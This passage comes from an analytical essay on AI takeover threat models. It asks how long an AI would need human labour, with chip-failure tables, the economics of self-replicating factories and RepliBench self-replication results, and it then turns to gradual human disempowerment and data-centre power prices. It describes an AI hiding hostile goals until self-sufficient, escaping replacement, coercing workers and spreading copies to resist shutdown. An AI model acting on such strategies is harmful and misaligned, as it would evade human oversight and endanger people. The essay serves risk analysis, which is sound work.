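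Jha and Moses Shayo provided stronger evidence of cause and effect with an experiment in Israel. They gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Randomisation makes it unlikely that this group was more peaceful to begin with. However, the experiment measured votes, not violence, and it may have worked by making people think about costs of conflict that a calculating AI would already have considered.

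None of this evidence covers a party that could replace its trading partner with machines. A country that conquers another usually still needs people to work in the factories and fields. These studies are therefore most relevant to an AI that still depends on human labour.

Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, yet they fought each other in the First World War. Salib and Goldstein mention the war as a possible example of an attack driven by shifting power. German leaders feared that Russia would be much stronger once it completed a rearmament programme in 1917, and some preferred to fight before then. One war can't disprove the claim that trade makes war less likely, but this one shows that fear of future weakness can outweigh the gains from trade.

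The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether a country goes to war depends more on the trade its leaders expect in the future than on the trade it has now. This could explain both the general pattern and the exceptions. A country that depends on others has good reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue, but if it expects to lose that trade, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Japan relied heavily on American oil until the United States cut off supplies in 1941. Within months, Japan went to war, partly to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

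Copeland's theory applies to AI with one important difference. Japan had lost access to something it still needed, whereas an AI might expect to stop needing human work because machines could do it instead. It would then have less and less to lose by attacking, even if its trade with people was still growing.

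## How long would an AI need human labour?

An AI would need human labour until machines could mine, make, move and repair everything its computers depend on. Today that work probably takes tens of millions of people. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all of it range from about ten years to never. An AI could become dangerous before then, because it might control the people it still needed or run for years on the hardware it already had.

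### What keeps an AI running

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The computers need constant electricity, so people have to fuel and repair the power stations and maintain the lines. Pumps, fans and often water have to carry away the heat. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large model, reports that the chips' speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday was hotter.

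Data centre equipment also breaks often. Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and network switches and cables caused 35 of those stops, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. A data centre therefore needs a supply of many ordinary spare parts as well as chips.

The chips have the most demanding supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on discs of very pure silicon from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu in Japan. To melt the silicon, manufacturers need crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. TSMC prints the finest layers of the circuit with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Inside each machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits droplets of molten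 tin about 50,000 times a second to produce ultraviolet light, and mirrors from Zeiss, also German, focus it. The memory beside the processor comes from companies such as SK Hynix in South Korea.

That makes seven companies in six places, not counting the suppliers of the gases, the light-sensitive chemicals, the packaging and the parts inside ASML's machine. Their workers include miners, chemists, opticians, vacuum engineers and the technicians who restart machines when they stop.

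Much of what semiconductor workers know is not in any manual. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate about how much this matters between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings prevent a certain fault in one particular machine.

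Cotra replies that chip makers would profit from training AI on their workers' unwritten knowledge, so it may not stay in people's heads. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies are plausible, but trial and error in a chip plant is slow because each silicon wafer takes about three months to process.

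Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it, and to work out how much of TSMC's work is already automated.

### Upkeep, replacement and growth

Self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems and machines can maintain and expand their own physical base without human labour. Cotra turned this into a test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If every human being suddenly dropped dead, could the AIs keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? To pass, they would have to cross three thresholds:

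- Upkeep: machines can run the existing power stations and data centres and swap broken parts for spares.
- Replacement: machines can make new chips, turbines and robots as fast as the old ones wear out.
- Expansion: machines can make more than they lose, and can find land, ore and power for the extra ones.

Replacement is much harder than upkeep because it requires the whole chip supply chain. The step from replacement to expansion is probably shorter, since machines that can build a chip plant to replace a worn-out one can presumably build a second. They do have to build faster than things break. Freitas and Merkle write this as

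R = b − m

where R is the growth rate of a population of replicators, b the number of copies each one makes in a year and m the rate at which they fail. Robots that each build one copy a year but last only six months have b = 1 and m = 2, so their numbers shrink.

Cotra expects that AIs could at first run more copies of themselves on existing hardware by making their software smaller and more efficient. Later they would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against solar storms.

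### A million chips and no new ones

Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, or they would be killing themselves too. That is slightly too strict. An AI that could manage upkeep alone might live on its existing chips while it worked out how to replace them. The time it would have depends on how fast the chips fail. If a share f fails each year and nothing replaces them, a stock of N₀ chips shrinks to

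N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f)^t

after t years. Estimates of f differ enormously, partly because people count different things. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, which would be 17.5% a year. But that figure matches all the interruptions in Meta's run, including those in which the chips were fine. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faulty chip memory another 72. On 16,384 chips over 54 days, that comes to 9% a year, the rate that Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates. The article multiplies this by three to get 27% over three years, but a shrinking stock has fewer chips left to fail, so the loss would be 25%.

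The same article repeats an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used chips last three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced this estimate to an anonymous investor's tweet, apparently about an interview the architect was paid to give. He cites two pieces of contrary evidence: Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and a 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, the model before the H100. Companies scrap working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't buy newer chips would keep the old ones.

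Goedecke's best evidence is Titan, an American supercomputer. In its coolest section, over 95% of the graphics chips survived three years, a loss of about 1.7% a year. But Titan had a lot of human help. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that its 18,688 chips went through three rounds of rework in nearly seven years, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards.

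IBM's experience suggests what might happen without such help. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM saw 2% to 5% of hardware fail each month in its AI clusters, and much of it had to go back to the vendor for repair. Suppose an AI starts with a million chips, and in the IBM cases suppose that every failure costs it a chip for good:

| Chips lost | Basis | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
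|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | Titan's coolest chips | 950,000 | 840,000 | 40 years |
| 9% a year | Meta's training run | 750,000 | 390,000 | 7 years |
| 2% a month | IBM's lower rate, no repairs | 480,000 | 89,000 | 3 years |
| 5% a month | IBM's higher rate, no repairs | 160,000 | 2,000 | 1 year |

The 40 years in the first row shouldn't be taken seriously, because Titan ran for less than seven and old chips may fail faster than new ones. But the gap between the first and last rows suggests how much repair could extend the hardware's life. An AI with robots that could clean contacts, swap boards and strip dead servers for parts might keep running for most of a decade, while one without them might last a year or two.

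The AI could also use better software to run more copies on its remaining chips. If it halved the computing each copy needed every year, it could keep the same number of copies running even in the last row, where it loses 46% of its chips a year. Improvements that fast would eventually run out. The AI would also need spare chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large clusters need 5% to 20% more capacity than they use, to cover failures.

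Power would probably fail long before the chips did, because a gas-fired station stops soon after its gas supply does. An AI that attacked early would therefore need machines able to run a power supply from the first day, and its chips would have to last until it had rebuilt the rest of the supply chain. That would be very risky if Lee is right that restarting the chip plants could take decades, but it might not be if Cotra is right about how fast a capable AI could learn.

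### How fast could robot factories multiply?

Once machines could do all the work, their numbers could grow very quickly. *The industrial explosion*, the 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. It predicted three phases, starting with AI directing human workers, followed by autonomous factories and then by machines that build with atomic precision. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought discussion, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for a doubling every week and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

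Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure of about a year by a different method. He used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry owns. From these he calculated the maximum growth rate of the whole system if it reinvested its output and robots did all the work.

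A simplified economy with one product shows why the answer is so high. Its growth rate is

g = s × a − w

where a is what the machines produce in a year as a fraction of their own value, s is the share of output that goes into new machines and w is the share of machines that wear out. Suppose a is 0.8 and w is 0.1. If people consume four-fifths of output, roughly as they do now, the economy grows by 6% a year. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. People don't reinvest everything today partly because there would be no workers for the extra factories. Robots would remove that limit, since factories could build them too.

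Binder used 2017 production methods and assumed no new science. Construction delays lengthen his doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power brings it closer to two years. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much poorer ores would slow growth only a little. He expects only cheap oil to run short.

The start would be slower because the world has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make them quickly. If suitable AI existed today, Binder expects total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

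These estimates describe what would follow from full automation and give little help in predicting when it will come. They are also coarse, because an average over 402 industries can hide a part that only one company in the world knows how to make. Binder found that growth would barely change if robots and chips cost ten times as much. That allows for a robot that lasts six months instead of five years, but not for one that wears out in a week.

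He also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He offers this as a reason not to expect a slowdown. But such an economy could also double four times and still stop without people, so very fast growth would not prove that machines had become self-sufficient.

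Waste heat would eventually end the growth. An industry that started with a thousandth of the world's present power use would need about 18 doublings to reach the 3°C limit worked out earlier. That would take 18 years at one doubling a year, or 18 weeks at one a week.

### Ordinary machines as a replicator

Robots, mines and chip plants that together build more of themselves are a replicator in the same sense as grey goo, and a far more plausible one. Grey goo has to fit every ability it needs into a machine the size of a bacterium, and nobody has built even the arm it would use to assemble copies. Industry spreads those abilities over thousands of kinds of machine, almost all of which already exist. It has been copying itself for two centuries with human labour, and only that labour would have to be replaced.

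A factory can also ship its products to distant sites, so industry doesn't have to spread outwards from its edge the way a colony of nanomachines would.

A factory that took a year to copy itself would be about 300,000 times slower than Freitas's nanomachine, which he assumed would take 100 seconds. People would notice the factories and have years to stop them. But the factories' owners and customers would be getting rich from them and might not want them stopped.

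### Where robots stand in 2026

Robots are cheaper in 2026 than they were a few years ago, but they still can't replace most manual workers. According to Cotra, manufacturers produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, though these aren't very useful yet. Binder puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500, and says Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Some factories are almost fully automatic, but people still move objects by hand between the machines.

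Cotra and Binder think robots mainly need a better mind to control them. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a well-controlled machine can do skilled work. Amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. An AI also wouldn't have to work at benches designed for human hands, because engineers could bolt the tool straight onto the robot's arm.

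Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas he says a typical robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days.

The economics of replacing workers with robots depend heavily on reliability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. If it broke down every week, it would earn about $5,000 between repairs, and an expensive repair could use up most of that.

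### Copying software

AI systems have made faster progress at copying themselves as software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to spread across the internet, such as getting past the identity checks for financial services and buying computing time from a cloud company. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

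The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They were weaker at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping their access. The Institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every step in a row without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted. Newer models may well do better.

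Even a perfect score would not bring an AI closer to physical self-sufficiency. Each copy needs a chip that someone has made and electricity that someone is generating. If an AI with a million chips copies itself onto another million that belong to other people, it runs on twice as many chips, but the new ones wear out like the old ones and depend on the same grid and factories.

Copying does weaken people's control over an AI in another way. The owner of a single data centre can switch off an AI that runs only there. If copies are running on rented machines in 30 countries, people may have to shut down computers they need themselves to stop it. An AI could therefore become hard to turn off while it still depended completely on human labour.

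### What dependence would deter

An AI that needs people to run the grid has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it could wait until it no longer needs them. A secure AI with a very long-term goal would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years, and in the meantime it might behave exactly like an AI that wanted lasting peace. Waiting is harder for an AI whose owner plans to replace it next year. It would have to escape, trust its successor to want the same things, or act while it still depended on people.

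An AI could also try to shorten the time it needs human labour. It would hardly need to scheme, because companies already want to automate mines, warehouses and chip plants, and it could simply give them good advice. Cotra suggests that if a current model tried to take over, people could watch for steps towards greater self-sufficiency. But many of those steps would look like ordinary investment, which some of them would be.

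An AI that acted early would have to take control without killing the workers. Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce some people into building what they needed, as an AI secretly does in the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse.

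Workers could lose their bargaining power well before an AI stopped needing their labour. Skilled workers would be hard to compel, because a technician who alone understands a machine can ruin a month's output and blame the machine. But that power comes from knowing things the AI doesn't. As AI systems learn the skilled parts of each job, people are left with lifting, carrying and fitting, which an overseer can easily check through a camera.

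Dependence also protects only the people an AI depends on. If an AI needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers would need food, medicine and training, but even if each of them needed ten other people to provide these, the total would be about 7%. Cotra wants to track how many people an AI would need, because a takeover gets easier as that number falls. An AI that needs a thousand people might get by with a few willing helpers and some prisoners, while one that needs a million has to run something like a country.

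AI's need for human labour will probably fall for commercial reasons, regardless of any AI's goals. Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, since AI companies could build or buy slow parts of the supply chain. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added that companies trying to build chip plants in the United States can't find enough trained people.

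A firm that replaces its last technicians saves their wages. If the need for those technicians was part of an AI's reason not to destroy humanity, everyone loses that protection, and the firm loses no more than anyone else. Binder makes a similar point about governments. If one state banned the robots, the factories would be built in neighbouring countries, and even an agreement between the United States and China would have to stop every other country from building them.

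### The case for a long dependence

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

His main reason is that physical technology usually takes longer than people expect, even after it works. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, and the remaining 1% took much longer than people had hoped.

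Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Cotra asked him whether, if production doubled every year, they should extrapolate that trend. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the total built would pass 100 million after about 13 years, which is within his range. So they disagree more about whether today's humanoids count as good prototypes than about how fast production could grow.

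He also suggests that matching some human abilities may require technology nobody has. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Self-repairing cells might similarly give human hands a lasting advantage over steel and plastic. Cotra replies that a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop something closer to biology, perhaps even microscopic replicators. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but thinks it could take them decades.

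Lee's case is strongest on the last few tasks in a job. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap, specialised machines and to hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or repairing it. As they expanded, they would add both machines and people. These jobs are scattered across the world. If an essential material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee therefore doubts that a thousand people could ever keep an AI civilisation going, and thinks it might take millions or tens of millions.

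Market forces alone probably won't make AI self-sufficient soon, because a company has little to gain from spending a fortune on a machine to do the last 1% of a job when a person will do it for an ordinary wage. But an AI that wanted to stop depending on people might pay for the machine anyway.

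## Could humans lose their resources without being attacked?

In principle, humans could lose their resources through trade alone. If AI-run firms grew rich enough, they could buy up the land, energy and materials people live on, without breaking a contract, until people could no longer afford them. Trade would give people no protection in this case. The outcome would depend on who owned the firms and whether governments still had a reason to protect people whose work, taxes and consent they no longer needed.

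According to premise R5 of the resource-competition argument, the AI takes what it wants because taking serves its goal better than paying. In this scenario, the AI pays for resources and doesn't need a hostile goal, since each system can do its job for the firm that runs it. Moravec described an early version of the idea, in which robot industries bid the price of matter and energy beyond what humans can afford.

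### How people become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of how this could happen, argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and they can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without human work. In the United States, households do about 70% of the spending and workers receive about 60% of the income.

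Their mechanism runs roughly like this:

1. Firms hand work, and then decisions, to AI, because firms that don't are slower and lose business. People stop training for jobs that machines will soon do, which makes the next replacement easier.
2. Income that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the machines. People buy a smaller share of what the economy makes, so firms have less reason to make what people want.
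3. Governments draw most of their revenue from AI profits instead of wages, and lose a reason to keep people educated and productive.
4. Machines take over policing, soldiering and office work. There are fewer officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and protests put less pressure on the government.
5. AI firms spend part of their wealth on lobbying and persuasion, so the laws and public opinion that might have reversed the earlier steps come to support them.

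Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains they rely on. The case for the first is much stronger, since it follows almost directly once machines do most of the work and receive most of the money. The second also requires the price of necessities to rise faster than whatever income people have left.

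### Industry that drifts

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the industrial side of this earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines software that manages companies better than human managers do. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it.

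For years the web of firms sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that it has harmed consumers. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on them for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story three ways. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in the third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who provides it. If one company gave its AI better goals and slowed down, another would take its place. He therefore thinks people would have to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each AI.

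The story is weakest at the end, where firms that began by selling to people keep expanding when few people can buy anything. Critch's only explanation is that training left the firms with opaque objectives that were once good for business. Oxygen is also a poor example, because burning the whole biosphere would use up very little of it. Farmland and fresh water would run short long before oxygen did.

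Critch nevertheless considers this outcome likely. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives a 35% chance that people lose control of an early, highly capable AI and die as a result, and a further 50% chance that they keep control at first but die out through what he calls industrial dehumanization. One reason is that he expects a growing and increasingly powerful minority of people to accept it. He proposes strengthening industries that exist to care for humans, such as medicine, so that somebody with money and influence always profits from keeping people alive.

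A reader replied that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose extinction, so the hard part would be agreeing that it was coming. I find this more plausible than Critch's 50%, but their opposition would help little if agreement came as late as it does in his story. Others who take such a future seriously consider it much less likely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines how AI might concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, and calls this a tail risk.

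### What oil states suggest

Governments funded by oil or minerals are the closest thing to a test of the third step. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations invest in people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power. Oil money weakens the first reason. Economists call the result the resource curse, because countries rich in resources often do worse for their citizens than countries with varied economies.

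Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the results can differ. Each earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* cites figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the money when they have reason to fear a revolt.

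Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once AI surveillance and cheap armed drones are available. They are more hopeful about the example of Norway, whose oil fund holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, so the order of events seems to matter, and countries that are democratic now may have time to prepare. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers, and Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government no longer does.

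### Who would own the machines?

People could live without wages if they owned the capital, but many own very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, and the essay predicts that they will receive nearly all of it once machines can do every job. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of their wealth is property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses are not used to run robot factories.

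Owning capital at the start also doesn't guarantee power later. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, so their history is evidence of relative but not absolute disempowerment.

Governments could also tax the machines' owners and share out the money. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer relied on their taxes and so had less need of their cooperation. They would have to rely on elections and courts to keep restraining it.

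Drago and Laine add that a country which pays its people an income may fall behind one that doesn't. If the payment is small, it falls behind slowly. Suppose two economies would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested everything, but one gives 2% of its income to its people instead. That economy grows by 19.6% a year, and after 50 years its rival is only about 18% larger. A government might still begrudge the 2%, especially during an arms race, but competition alone wouldn't force it to stop paying.

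### A small share of a very large economy

If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2% of it would be twice today's total income. That would buy plenty of anything machines can make more of, but it might not buy plenty of land and energy. If their supply is fixed, the amount people can buy depends on their share of total income rather than the size of their income.

Let h be people's share of all income, n the share of all land and energy they need to live, and θ the share of all spending that goes on land and energy. People can afford what they need only if

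h ≥ n × θ

The size of the economy doesn't appear. Suppose a law guarantees people 2% of all income and they need 5% of the land and energy:

| | Total income | People's income | Share of spending on land and energy | Cost of what people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Land and energy prices keep pace with growth | 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 50 |
| Land and energy prices outrun growth | 10,000 | 200 | 60% | 300 |

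In the second row, people still spend a quarter of their income on necessities and have 150 left for other goods, which are probably very cheap. In the third row, people have a hundred times their old income, but necessities cost 600 times as much, so they can buy only two-thirds of what they need.

Prices might rise that far if machines became cheap and plentiful but still needed land and energy to run. They might never rise that far if industry found more land and energy, for instance in space. With a guaranteed share of 5% or more, people in this example would be safe however high prices rose, because land and energy can't account for more than 100% of spending.

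Without a guarantee, ordinary shareholders could do much worse, even if prices only kept pace with growth. Suppose people own 2% of the world's capital, which returns 20% a year, and AI-run firms reinvest everything they earn. People spend a quarter of their first year's return on necessities. The cost of necessities then rises by 20% a year, along with the economy, while people's capital grows by 15% in the first year and more slowly after that. Few people would see the danger while their capital was growing, which it would do for about 18 years, reaching nearly seven times its starting value. By the 24th year they would have spent it all. If capital returned 5% a year, running out would take 84 years.

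Owning land directly would help, since someone who owns a field and the solar panels on it doesn't have to pay the going price for either. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But a property tax that rose with the land's value could force the owner to sell, and so could a government that wanted the site for a power station.

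### What data centres take today

A mild form of this competition has already begun. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Five of the buyers, all technology companies, now invest more each year than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

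The effect on prices is clearest in PJM, the largest regional grid in the United States, which covers all or part of 13 states. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available in a future year. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price of keeping one megawatt available for a day rose from $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the year after. It has been at least $325 in every auction since. Data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 of the about 5,250 megawatts that PJM (2025) added to its forecast of peak demand for the year from June 2027.

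PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion auction in July 2026 to data centres, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. In the previous auction, the figure was $6.5 billion, of which Utility Dive said about $6.2 billion was for data centres that nobody had built yet. Households will help to pay for these data centres, some of which may never be built, even though nobody broke a contract.

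The sums are still modest for most households. PJM's grid serves about 67 million people, so $6.3 billion is roughly $94 per person for the year, and businesses will pay part of that. PJM (2026) adds that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own power stations or have separate contracts.

Worldwide, data centres need very little land and water. If solar farms that averaged 10 watts per square metre supplied all 950 terawatt-hours, they would cover about 11,000 square kilometres, less than 0.01% of the Earth's land. If all data centres in 2025 had relied entirely on evaporating water for cooling, which many don't, they would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometres, less than 0.02% of the water people withdraw each year. Local competition can be much fiercer. A one-gigawatt data centre cooled only by evaporation would need about 35 million litres a day, roughly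 as much as 100,000 Americans use at home.

Richer buyers can already raise the price of something everyone needs, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the catastrophe would require much more. People still run the companies that operate data centres, mostly to serve other people, and the supply of electricity can grow. The IEA says data centres don't necessarily raise electricity prices, and can even lower them on a grid with spare capacity by spreading fixed costs over more customers. New Jersey's investigators blame PJM's prices partly on obstacles to building new power stations, which governments could remove.

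People have also resisted rising costs. Pennsylvania's governor sued PJM over them and won a price cap. Techstrong IT reports that without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 instead of $325, raising the total for the same capacity to about $28 billion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would watch their own decline without organising against it.

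This is a fair criticism, but the price cap worked because governors need the votes of people who pay electricity bills, and courts and grid operators still answer to governments. Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will need those people less as AI profits replace wages in the tax base. That change has a long way to go, since taxes on all companies made up only 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.
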